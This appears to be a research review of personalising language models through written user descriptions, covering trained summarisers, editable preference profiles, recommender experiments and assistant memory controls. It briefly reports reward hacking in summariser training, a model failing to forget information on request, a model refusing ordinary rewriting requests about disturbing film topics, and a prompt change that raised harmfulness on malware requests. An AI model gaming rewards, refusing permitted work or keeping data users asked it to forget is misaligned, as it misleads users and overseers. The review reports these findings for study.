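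Small changes to a model's weights do less harm. Huang and colleagues tested two models on general knowledge and reasoning before and after editing their weights, and no average score fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. These averages cover five edits, so they don't show what would happen after a user had added hundreds of preferences.

**Safety testing.** Gao and colleagues' concern that fine-tuning can invalidate a model's safety tests remains reasonable, and none of the personalisation experiments above measured safety after training on one user's data. But adding text to a prompt can change safety behaviour too. Gârbacea and Tan gave models written hypotheses about when to answer risky requests. With a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average harmfulness score on one benchmark (where 1 is the most harmful) fell from 0.50 to 0.36, but the score for requests to write malware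 rose from 0.45 to 0.75.

Those hypotheses were about safety, so a rule about greetings would probably have much less effect. Still, a developer can't assume that a model is as safe as it was in testing just because its weights haven't changed. Removing either the text or a separate adapter restores the original model. The advantage of text is that a developer can read it and reject a dangerous instruction before the model receives it.

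## Can a model be trained to write better descriptions of a user?

PROSE prompts a model to test and revise its descriptions of a user, but doesn't train the model to write better ones. Fine-tuning on one person's edits does train the model, but produces no description that people can read. A mixed design trains one model to turn any user's history into a short description, which a second model then uses. This design needs training only once for all users, and still keeps each user's record as text.

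### A summariser and a generator

*POPI* describes the design as two functions. A summariser *f* takes the signals *s*ᵢ from user *i*, such as a few choices between two answers, and produces a description *z*ᵢ. A generator *g* takes a new request *x* and the description, and produces a response *y*:

*z*ᵢ = *f*(*s*ᵢ)

*y* = *g*(*x*, *z*ᵢ)

Both functions are language models shared by all users, and only *z*ᵢ differs between users. The models need no further training for a new user, because the summariser can write a description from that user's history. The same equations cover methods that store a vector for each user, but only one generator can use that vector, whereas any language model can read a text description.

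In the email example, *s*ᵢ could contain the draft and the edited version, *z*ᵢ could be "no greeting for close colleagues", and *x* would be the next request. The systems below learned from choices rather than edits, but an edit also shows which of two texts the user preferred.

### Why text calls for reinforcement learning

Because the description *z*ᵢ is text, the training program can't trace an error back through the generator to adjust the summariser. The summariser picks each word by sampling, and there is nothing halfway between "short" and "formal". If *z*ᵢ were a vector, a small change to its numbers would slightly change the output, so developers could train both models together. Developers can't use supervised fine-tuning alone unless they have good descriptions for the model to copy.

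They can, however, measure whether a finished description helps. Reinforcement learning needs only that score. POPI repeats these steps:

1. The summariser writes eight descriptions of the same user.
2. With each description in its prompt, the generator compares two responses, one of which the user is known to prefer.
3. Each description earns a higher reward the more it shifts the generator towards the preferred response.
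4. Training makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Here is an invented case with four descriptions, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the email the user chose:

| Description | Probability of the right email | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear and professional" | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.19 |
| "Friendly tone" | 0.55 | −0.60 | −0.09 |
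| "Short emails" | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.00 |
| "No greeting for close colleagues" | 0.80 | −0.22 | +0.28 |

An earlier system, *RLPF* (2024), rewarded a summariser when its summaries helped a model predict what the user did next. It also penalised the summariser for moving too far from its original behaviour. Without such a penalty, training can lead to reward hacking, where a summary scores well without being good. POPI uses the same kind of penalty.

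### Predicting what a user will choose

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, introduced PLUS (preference learning using summarization), which they presented at the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR. PLUS pairs the summariser with a reward model, which scores responses instead of writing them. If *r*(*A* | *z*) is the score of response *A* for a user with description *z*, the predicted probability that this user prefers *A* to *B* is

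σ(*r*(*A* | *z*) − *r*(*B* | *z*))

where σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training alternates between the two models. The reward model learns to predict choices from the current descriptions, and the summariser then learns to write descriptions that improve those predictions.

The researchers tested PLUS on four datasets. In Pets, half the users prefer to talk about cats and half about dogs. Two versions of UltraFeedback have artificial users, who value either helpfulness or honesty in P-2 and some of four qualities in P-4. PRISM contains conversations between real people and language models, and the researchers trained on data from 1,000 of those people. The summariser received two to four past choices per user, and its prompt limited each summary to 50 words, or 100 for PRISM.

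The table shows the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly. All of them started from the same small model, which has half a billion weights.

| What the reward model knows about the user | Pets | P-2 | P-4 | PRISM, known users | PRISM, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.2 | 58.1 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| A vector of 512 numbers (VPL) | 100 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
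| Past choices as in-context examples | 100 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Descriptions from an untrained summariser | 96.2 | 59.9 | 56.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS | 99.8 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| True preferences (survey answers for PRISM) | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

On P-2, training the summariser added almost ten points and brought PLUS level with the oracle. Using a more capable summariser without this training was less effective, as even a larger reward model reached only 59.3% with descriptions from GPT-4o.

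The gain almost disappeared with real people. On new conversations with known users, PLUS was 1.6 points better than an untrained summariser. For 308 people who weren't in the training data, it was 2.6 points worse, and the best result in the table came from the model that treated everyone alike. This matters because the main attraction of a shared summariser is that it should work for new people. Nam and colleagues think the dataset was too small for the variety of people in it.

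PLUS did work for new users in a simpler test. After training on preferences for cats and dogs, it predicted the choices of people who preferred birds or rabbits 93.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the untrained summariser, 72.5% for examples and 44.8% for the vector. The trained summariser had apparently learned to look for the kind of animal a user preferred. When the untrained summariser failed, it often described something irrelevant, such as a liking for short, factual information.

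### Writing what a user wants

POPI trains descriptions to help a model (the generator) write. Its loss is the DPO objective from the previous section with the sign reversed and the description added to the generator's input, so π(*y* | *x*) becomes π(*y* | *x*, *z*ᵢ). The original model, π_ref, still receives only the request.

Developers use the same loss to train both models. They first train the summariser by reinforcement learning while keeping the generator fixed, and can then train the generator on the finished descriptions.

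*POPI* shows that the average loss breaks down into three parts:

loss = generator error + constant − *I*(choice; *z* | *x*)

The generator error is the gap between the generator's predictions and users' actual choices, given the descriptions. The last term, mutual information, measures how much a description helps predict a choice once the request is known. It is zero if every user gets the same description. But a generic description can lower the loss by reducing the generator's error, so a low loss doesn't prove that the description contains anything specific to the user.

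The main tests used three sets of artificial users. ELIX users want scientific explanations at one of five levels, from an elementary school child to an expert. Review users differ in the length and sentiment of the reviews they like. Roleplay users each have a detailed invented personality. The summariser received four of a user's past choices, or eight for Roleplay. GPT-4o, which was given the user's true profile, then compared each response with one from a model given no information about the user, so a win rate of 50% means no benefit.

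| Method | Tokens added (ELIX) | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generator not trained* | | | | |
| Raw history | 3,175 | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Untrained summariser | 536 | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| POPI | 53 | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| *Generator trained* | | | | |
| Raw history | 3,175 | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| Untrained summariser | 536 | 40.4% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| User vector (LoRe) | 1 | 51.0% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
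| User vector (PAL-B) | 1 | 51.7% | 78.4% | 33.0% |
| POPI | 53 | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

(The margins of error are about 3 to 5 points.)

POPI's descriptions became much shorter during training, although nothing in the loss rewards brevity. Shortness alone doesn't explain the results, since an untrained summariser told to be brief wrote 79 tokens and won only 47.5% of comparisons on ELIX. A few words may be enough on ELIX because it has only five kinds of user. POPI's descriptions averaged 321 tokens on Review and 200 on Roleplay.

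Raw history can still work better than a description when the generator is trained to use it. On AlignX, a large dataset of forum discussions, a generator trained on raw history shifted towards the user's preferred response in 74.6% of cases, compared with 71.1% for the full version of POPI. The raw history took 1,403 tokens, while POPI's description took 152.

### Do the descriptions work with other models?

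CLIPR's rules often worked for models that hadn't written them. The best evidence that trained descriptions also work for other models involves simple preferences. POPI tested its descriptions on eight models that weren't used in training, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. The table shows average win rates.

| What the model received | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 63.1% | 62.9% | 43.0% |
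| Untrained summariser | 55.8% | 54.3% | 47.6% |
| POPI | 70.8% | 79.9% | 52.6% |

The averages hide some failures. On Roleplay, three of the eight models did worse with POPI's descriptions than with no information about the user, and Claude 4 Sonnet won only 37.6% of comparisons. On ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 did better with the raw history (79.4%) than with POPI's description (70.9%). A capable model may find useful details in the history that the summariser left out.

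Keeping the generator fixed while the summariser learns seems to be essential if the descriptions are to work with other generators. In a smaller test, POPI alternated between training the two models over several rounds, and the descriptions grew from 223 tokens to 2,048. They still worked about as well with the generator trained alongside the summariser, but with the original generator the win rate fell from 52.5% to 17.0%, because the two models had adapted to each other.

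PLUS also alternates, but its descriptions helped other models. For the 308 new PRISM users, a reward model given each person's survey answers rated GPT-4o's responses higher with a description than without one 72% of the time. However, a reward model of this kind predicted new users' real choices only 62.3% of the time. In a more direct test using those real choices, GPT-4o picked the response the person had preferred in 72.1% of cases with a description and 65.9% without one. The more capable GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% either way.

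Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, made transfer the main goal. Their summariser, AlignXplore+, has eight billion weights and can update an old description from new choices without rereading the whole history. They trained it in two stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** A model wrote several descriptions of each user, each meant to help predict a different later choice, without seeing what the user chose. The researchers discarded descriptions that led to a wrong prediction and had a model merge the rest. This produced 540,000 training examples.
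- **Reinforcement learning.** The reward was the probability that another model gave to the user's actual choice. An early description also earned credit if later updates to it predicted well.

Across nine benchmarks, AlignXplore+ averaged 75.1%, compared with 72.1% for the same model before training and 73.6% for the far larger DeepSeek-R1. These tests had no user-vector baseline, unlike those of PLUS and POPI. A model fine-tuned to read raw histories averaged only 70.5% but was much better at recommendations. It predicted film choices 97.9% of the time, compared with 75.8% for AlignXplore+, whose short descriptions can't list every film a person has liked.

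When two other models read the descriptions, training improved results by 3 to 18 points on datasets that AlignXplore+ had trained on, but by only 0.8 to 2.5 points on new ones.

How well descriptions transferred between tasks depended on the direction. Descriptions based on forum discussions predicted the same user's news choices 74.9% of the time, up from 57.9% before training. Descriptions based on news clicks predicted preferred forum responses 51.1% of the time, close to guessing. Training can't recover a preference that the history doesn't show, so an email assistant would probably learn little about which greetings a user prefers from the articles they read.

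### Personal constitutions from a dozen choices

A system can also search for a good description without training any model. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse Anthropic's Constitutional AI. They start from people's choices and look for the constitution *c*, a list of at most *n* principles, that maximises

agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*))

Here *p*ₒ stands for the original choices and *p*_M(*c*) for the choices a language model *M* makes when it follows *c*. The algorithm prompts a model for principles that could explain each choice, groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. It then tests each of these on all the choices and keeps the principles with the highest number of right answers minus wrong answers.

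In one case study, the researchers wrote a constitution of three principles for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. One user had made 9 choices and the other 12. Each constitution helped a model reproduce its own user's choices but worked poorly for the other user.

This result shows very little about personal preferences. The researchers picked two users whose preferences differed, and they tested each constitution on the same choices they had used to write it. With nine choices, a principle can also fit by luck. A principle that votes at random has a 2% chance of matching at least eight of the nine choices, so among 100 such principles there is an 86% chance that at least one will match that many.

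A larger experiment did use separate test data. The researchers derived a constitution from 65 choices by human annotators, all reversed so that a model's usual judgement would be wrong. On 65 other reversed choices, the constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement from 27% to 66%. It also helped Claude models, though less, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance. The choices combined several people's judgements, so the experiment shows that short principles can generalise but not that they can describe one person.

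### Does an accurate description stay true and readable?

Training rewards a description for predicting the user's choices, so it can't distinguish the user's actual reasons from other explanations that fit the same choices. Findeis and colleagues make the same point about their principles, which match people's choices but may not be what people had in mind.

On PRISM, the reward model given people's survey answers predicted the choices of known users 62.6% of the time, and PLUS did so 62.9% of the time. These scores can't show whether a description or a survey answer is right when the two disagree.

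Training could also produce text that makes sense only to another model. To rule this out, POPI checked the vocabulary of its descriptions and found that 99.8% of the tokens were among the 50,000 most common English words. But familiar words can still make a confusing description. POPI's description for a preteen includes "Basic technical accuracy, but may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy". The one for a young child includes "Young child's grammar and sentence structure", which could mean that the assistant should write simply or write like a child. A user who wanted to correct either description would have to guess how the generator interprets it.

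People have rarely checked these descriptions. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 20 LinkedIn employees volunteered to rate user summaries written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. They gave the summaries an average of 4.05 for factual accuracy, apparently out of 5. As with MyScholarQA's profiles, a summary can be accurate without being useful. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their descriptions, but didn't test this.

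### How much text is enough, and how much of it is personal?

*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a user's history a model needs. Its method, ENOUGH, selects past records instead of writing a description. It adds one record at a time and stops when another isn't worth the extra tokens. To show why stopping matters, the researchers first gave a model a fixed number of records on six tasks, such as tagging films and writing headlines.

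| Records in the prompt | Tokens added | Quality index | Outputs worse than with no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96.2 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 97.6 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 560 | 98.5 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 918 | 98.7 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 1,755 | 97.9 | 31.7% |

Quality was highest with five records, but the share of outputs that the history made worse kept rising as the history grew. ENOUGH used about 510 tokens on average and made 15% of outputs worse. For some requests it used no history. When the researchers forced it to add three more records after it had stopped, the additions were worthwhile in 9.9% of cases and harmful in 35.9%.

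They also tested whether the records helped because they came from the right person. The user's own records raised the log-probability of the correct output by 0.041 per token. Closely matched records from other people raised it by 0.024, about 59% as much. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing how anyone does the task. Some of the other people may also have shared the user's preferences, since the records were matched without considering what those people had chosen. When the researchers swapped in another person's whole profile, the gain fell to 0.005.

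Written descriptions could have the same problem. One PLUS description says the user prefers detailed, factual answers with examples and clear explanations, which would suit many people. The win rates for PLUS and POPI compare responses written with the user's description to responses written without any description. Giving the model another user's description instead would show how much of the improvement comes from tailoring the description to the user.

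## Do readable rules give users insight and control?

The usual argument for storing preferences as text is that users can inspect and correct them. It depends on four claims:

- The user can read what the assistant has inferred.
- The text is a true account of what drives the assistant's output.
- Changing the text changes the output as the user intended.
- People do make such changes.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose an assistant has stored the rule "leave out the greeting in emails to close colleagues". The user might read this rule in the settings while the assistant omits greetings because it is imitating an old email in its prompt. Deleting the rule would then not bring the greetings back. Or the rule might work as written, but the user never opens the settings and so never learns that it exists.

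### Giving names to a model's numbers

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, present a method for turning part of a numerical preference model into statements that people can read and correct. The MIT researchers tested it on moral dilemmas and film choices.

An embedding model first turns each option *a* into a vector φ(*a*) of 4,096 numbers. Each person has a matching vector of weights, θ, and the probability that they choose *a* over *b* is

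σ(θ · (φ(*a*) − φ(*b*)))

Twenty choices can't determine 4,096 weights, because countless sets of weights would fit them equally well. The deleted greeting raised the same difficulty with only five explanations. The method therefore looks for a few differences that people plausibly care about:

1. It picks 100 pairs of options, some very similar and some very different.
2. For each pair, a language model lists five reasons to choose each option.
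3. The model groups these reasons into themes and condenses the themes into ten dimensions. Each has a name and a description of its low and high ends.
4. The model compares pairs of options on each dimension. The method uses these judgements to give every option a score.
5. For each dimension, the method finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts the scores.

The dimensions for films included humour, suspense and emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* as an example of low emotional depth and *The Color Purple* of high. The dimensions for dilemmas included privacy and respect for tradition. Ten weights, one for each named dimension, now represent a person's preferences.

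### Correcting an inference

Each time a user chooses between two options, the system can show three statements about what they seem to prefer, such as "You aren't into action intensity". The statements cover the dimensions on which the options differed most. In one format, users affirm or remove each statement. In the other, they can move it to any of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love".

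The system averages these responses into a second set of weights, θ̄. It then looks for the θ that minimises

−Σₜ log σ(θ · *u*ₜ) + (λ/2)|θ|² + (μ/2)|θ − θ̄|²

Here *u*ₜ is the difference between the chosen and rejected options on each dimension in choice *t*. The first term rewards weights that explain the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said. The constant μ sets how much the corrections count.

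In a hypothetical email example, the user picks a short draft without a greeting over a long, formal one. The system states that the user values conciseness and dislikes formality. If the user removes the statement about conciseness, the system attributes the choice more to the dislike of formality.

### Two experiments

The researchers recruited 450 people online for the dilemmas and 449 for the films, and preregistered their hypotheses. Each person made 20 choices in one of three conditions: without seeing any statements, with the affirm-or-remove format, or with the five levels. The model then predicted each choice from the other 19.

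For participants who saw no statements, the study compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions. For the others, it compared models with and without their corrections. This second group also compared the two resulting profiles on a six-point scale, where a positive average means they preferred the corrected one.

| Change to the model | Accuracy, tuned settings (points) | Accuracy, live settings (points) | Preference for corrected profile |
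|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: named dimensions | +8.1 | +7.3 | – |
| Dilemmas: affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas: five levels | +2.3 | +1.1* | +0.64 |
| Films: named dimensions | +6.8 | +4.6 | – |
| Films: affirm or remove | −0.7* | +0.1* | +1.07 |
| Films: five levels | +2.6 | +0.5* | +1.37 |

(* Not statistically significant.)

The main results use settings that the researchers tuned afterwards on one group of participants and tested on another. With these settings, named dimensions helped in both experiments. Corrections helped on dilemmas, but on films they helped only in the five-level format.

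The live settings, which produced the profiles people judged, gave the corrections more weight than was best for prediction. On films, neither format made a significant difference to accuracy. Participants still preferred the corrected profiles, and the average preference was about twice as strong on films as on dilemmas.

### Approval is not evidence of accuracy

People may have preferred the corrected profile only because it repeated what they had just told the system. Someone who removes "You love action" will probably like a profile that leaves out action, whether or not it predicts the next film they choose. Participants also rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate, but each person rated only one prediction from each model.

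The choices may also be an imperfect standard. Participants picked the film they would rather watch "right now", and someone who generally prefers serious drama may want a comedy after a long day. A correction could express a lasting preference that 20 choices don't show. Still, a user's approval of a profile doesn't establish that it will predict their choices, so the favourable ratings of ConstitutionMaker's and CLIPR's rules don't establish that those rules will.

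Corrections were most useful when the system had seen few choices. As it saw more, the models with and without corrections converged. This suggests asking users to check a new rule before the assistant has much other evidence.

### Is the text a true account?

In this system, the written profile describes the preference model almost fully, because it lists all ten dimensions and the model predicts from those alone. The dimensions' names may be imprecise, because each direction only approximates a language model's interpretation of a phrase such as "emotional depth".

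The drawback is that the model leaves out everything without a name. The ten dimensions captured about 15% of the variation among dilemmas and among films, though their predictions were no worse than those from ten directions chosen to capture as much variation as possible. For answers written by language models, which are closer to emails than dilemmas or films are, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test those dimensions with people.

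A rule in a prompt doesn't necessarily explain the model's output, because the model may also draw on the conversation and any retrieved examples. A user could check a rule such as "leave out the greeting" by removing it and asking for the same email several times. If the emails still have no greeting, something else is probably responsible.

### Profile edits that changed the wrong thing

Researchers have tested editable text profiles longest in recommender systems, which choose films, products or videos for a user. The effect of an edit is also easy to measure in these systems, because researchers can compare the rankings before and after it.

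In a 2024 study, a language model summarised a person's reviews as a profile, and a second model used the profile to predict how that person would rate each item. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) repeated the study and obtained similar accuracy in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*. They then tested whether editing a profile changed the recommendations.

In one test, researchers replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime and mystery thrillers, then predicted ratings for 330 films. Predicted ratings rose in every genre, by an average of 0.07 on a five-point scale. Crime films gained only slightly more than romances (0.086 versus 0.059), and the difference could be due to chance. On average, crime films moved up about four places in the ranking of 330.

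The profile did affect the predicted ratings. Across a sample of users and films, it accounted for 48.5% of the variation in predicted ratings, and the film accounted for 35.5%. Only 16.1% depended on the combination of profile and film, which is where a match between a user's taste and a film would have to appear. An edit therefore mostly raised or lowered the user's predicted ratings for films in general.

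The researchers also changed the model's internal calculations directly, to shift the user taste they represented from romance towards crime. A simple classifier applied to those calculations then put the probability that the user was a crime fan at 100%, up from 6%, but the average rank of crime films moved by at most 0.2 places. The new taste was present in the model's calculations, but the model did not use it to rank films.

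Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training task, not the text. The model learned from films that people had chosen to watch and review, so it had no examples of a film that didn't suit the user. When it had to rank a film that a user had reviewed against 99 that the user had not, it did no better than chance. A conventional system trained to rank films did much better, placing the reviewed film ahead of about 81% of the others on average. (The paper's conclusion still says that users can steer predictions by editing their profiles, which fits poorly with these results.)

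### When edits work, but weakly

Other systems do respond in the direction the user requests. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested requests to see more or less of 94 topics (19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies"). For each topic, they added a sentence with the request to ten users' profiles and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, score 100 films, half of which involved the topic.

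The researchers measured how often a film with the topic ranked above one without it. Asking for more of the topic raised this figure by 4.8 percentage points on average, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7. The figure moved in the requested direction for 89 topics when the user wanted more and for 76 when the user wanted less.

With a different ranking method, asking for less of a topic raised that topic's films by 4.7 points. The method compared the embedding of the profile with the embedding of each film's description, so the phrase "does not want to see war films" made the profile more similar to war films. Systems that retrieve rules by similarity could have the same problem with rules about what to avoid.

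The model handled content warnings less well than genres. Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies lowered their position by only about 0.1 points, apparently because the model often didn't know which films those were. When the researchers added this information to each film's description, the average effect over all topics grew to 13.0 points for requests for more of a topic and 16.8 for requests for less. Similarly, an email rule such as "No greeting for close colleagues" has little effect if the assistant can't tell who the close colleagues are.

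Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, possibly because it removed text that conflicted with the request, but rewriting would take the user more effort. In these tests, a language model did the rewriting. It often refused or misunderstood requests about disturbing subjects, so Zhou and colleagues had to exclude 53 content warnings.

### A deployed system with randomised tests

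Meta lets people edit the interests it infers for them on Instagram and Facebook. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which they built at Meta. A language model proposes interests from a person's recent activity, and the system keeps those with enough supporting events, such as videos the person watched. It shows users only some of the interests it uses, and it doesn't present these as everything that influences their recommendations.

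In one review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29% reflected a passing interest. A system can therefore observe behaviour correctly and still infer a preference that the user rejects. For example, an email assistant might see a user delete a greeting and write a rule about it that the user doesn't want.

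When a user adds or removes an interest, the system stores that decision separately from its own inferences and gives it priority. Otherwise, the next update could undo the correction. For an added interest, the system also:

- searches for matching videos
- reserves a few of the top places for them
- raises their scores in the ranking.

To measure these steps' contribution, the researchers randomly assigned users to versions with progressively fewer of them. Removing all the steps lowered the share of newly added interests that received a matching video the same day by 33.5 percentage points. The search accounted for 13.7 points, the reserved places for 11.1 and the higher scores for 8.7, although this split depends on the order in which the steps were removed.

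This is strong evidence that the edits changed what people saw. But the ordinary system also picked a matching video for a substantial share of new interests without these steps, so a user who adds "painting" and then sees a painting video can't tell whether the edit caused it.

The effect of removing an interest was harder to measure. Adding a step that demoted similar content made removed interests reappear 11.8% less often on the same day and 24.0% less often after 28 days. These are relative reductions, so they don't measure how often removed interests still came back.

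People's reactions were mixed. Those who had added an interest liked 11.55% of the videos that matched it and 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. As in the film experiment, what people say they want can differ from what they choose to watch. This comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the videos may partly explain these results.

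### What assistants let users see and change

Commercial assistants differ in how much of their memory they show users. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) distinguishes visible memory, which the user can read, from internal memory, which may stay hidden. It lists seven assistants, and all except Mistral's have some form of long-term memory turned on by default.

OpenAI documents the controls for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* covers those for Claude. Some of these controls depend on the user's plan and region.

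| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the assistant remembers | A summary that may omit details, and some of the sources behind a reply | A list of saved topics, and links to past chats that a reply refers to |
| Correcting it | Type a correction, highlight text in the summary or tell the assistant in a chat | Edit a topic or tell the assistant in a chat |
| Deleting a chat | May leave a separate saved memory | Leaves the memories made from it |
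| Sensitive subjects | Can appear in memory if the user shares them | Not saved unless the user opts in, and some never saved |

According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the topics in Claude's memory are short files that users can read, edit or delete. A correction to one file applies to all later conversations. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, so the files aren't the only personal information that can affect an answer.

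Gemini has a similar list of facts and instructions that people choose to save. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example and explains how to edit or delete each entry.

Deleting something completely can take several steps. To fully remove a saved memory from ChatGPT, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat where the information first came up. The same information may also be in files, connected apps or other chats, and OpenAI may keep a log of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) found that ChatGPT didn't remove information when a user asked it to forget.

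If a user deletes a rule such as "no greetings" but the assistant can still read the chats that led to it, the assistant might infer the rule again. A system could prevent this by recording that the user rejected the rule, much as Meta's system keeps removed interests separate from new inferences.

### Do people use these controls?

Published data on real use mostly cover how memories are created. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. Of these entries, 84 (4%) followed a message that explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. Twenty-five of the 80 people had ever made such a request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates.

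Neither percentage measures how often people correct or delete entries in the settings, because Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "forget". That search would also have missed requests worded differently. The results do show that ChatGPT started most of the entries itself, so users who never check the list won't know about many of them.

People may be more willing to change a rule when they see it while they are working. Almost all the students who tried Promptile made changes, though reviewing suggestions was part of their task. An email assistant could show "No greeting: close colleague" beside a draft, with a button to change the rule.

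Users also need to know where an entry came from. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot, recommends separating what users said from what the system concluded, and linking each reply to the memories the system retrieved for it. A user could then see that "no greetings" was a guess based on one deleted line. However, a link to a retrieved memory would not prove that the memory influenced the reply.

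### Who else can read the rules?

A readable memory can contain much more than style preferences. Of the entries that Dash and colleagues analysed, 28% contained personal data as European privacy law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fears or goals. One entry described a fear of failure in major career decisions. More than a third of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such information unless the user asked.

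These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and on the personal data categories it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average. The study found that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. But a true statement can become more sensitive when an assistant moves it from a long conversation into a short list.

Showing this list to the user is useful because it reveals inferences that would otherwise stay hidden, but it also makes them easy for other people to read. Popular Science warns that someone who gets into a ChatGPT account could look through its memories. For employer-provided accounts, Anthropic says that owners can't view or edit a person's individual memories in Claude, but that administrators can export them. A private note about a difficult manager could therefore reach the employer.

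Storing preferences as vectors or adapters makes them harder for a person to read, but it doesn't make them private. It would protect them more from a curious colleague than from the company that runs the assistant, because whoever controls the system can still use the vectors or adapters to predict the user's choices. The assistant may also reveal a preference through its answers, and the user has no list to check for sensitive information.

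Another option is to store less. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword a user's messages before they reach the assistant, so that the assistant can't link sensitive details to that person. By their measure, this worked for more than 94% of the reworded messages while keeping the messages' meaning.

An assistant can also leave out the reason for a rule. "No greeting in emails to Maria" is enough to write the next draft, and it reveals less than "the user and Maria are close friends". But the reason helps the assistant decide when the rule should apply. If the friendship ends, nothing in the shorter rule shows the user or the assistant that it needs to change.
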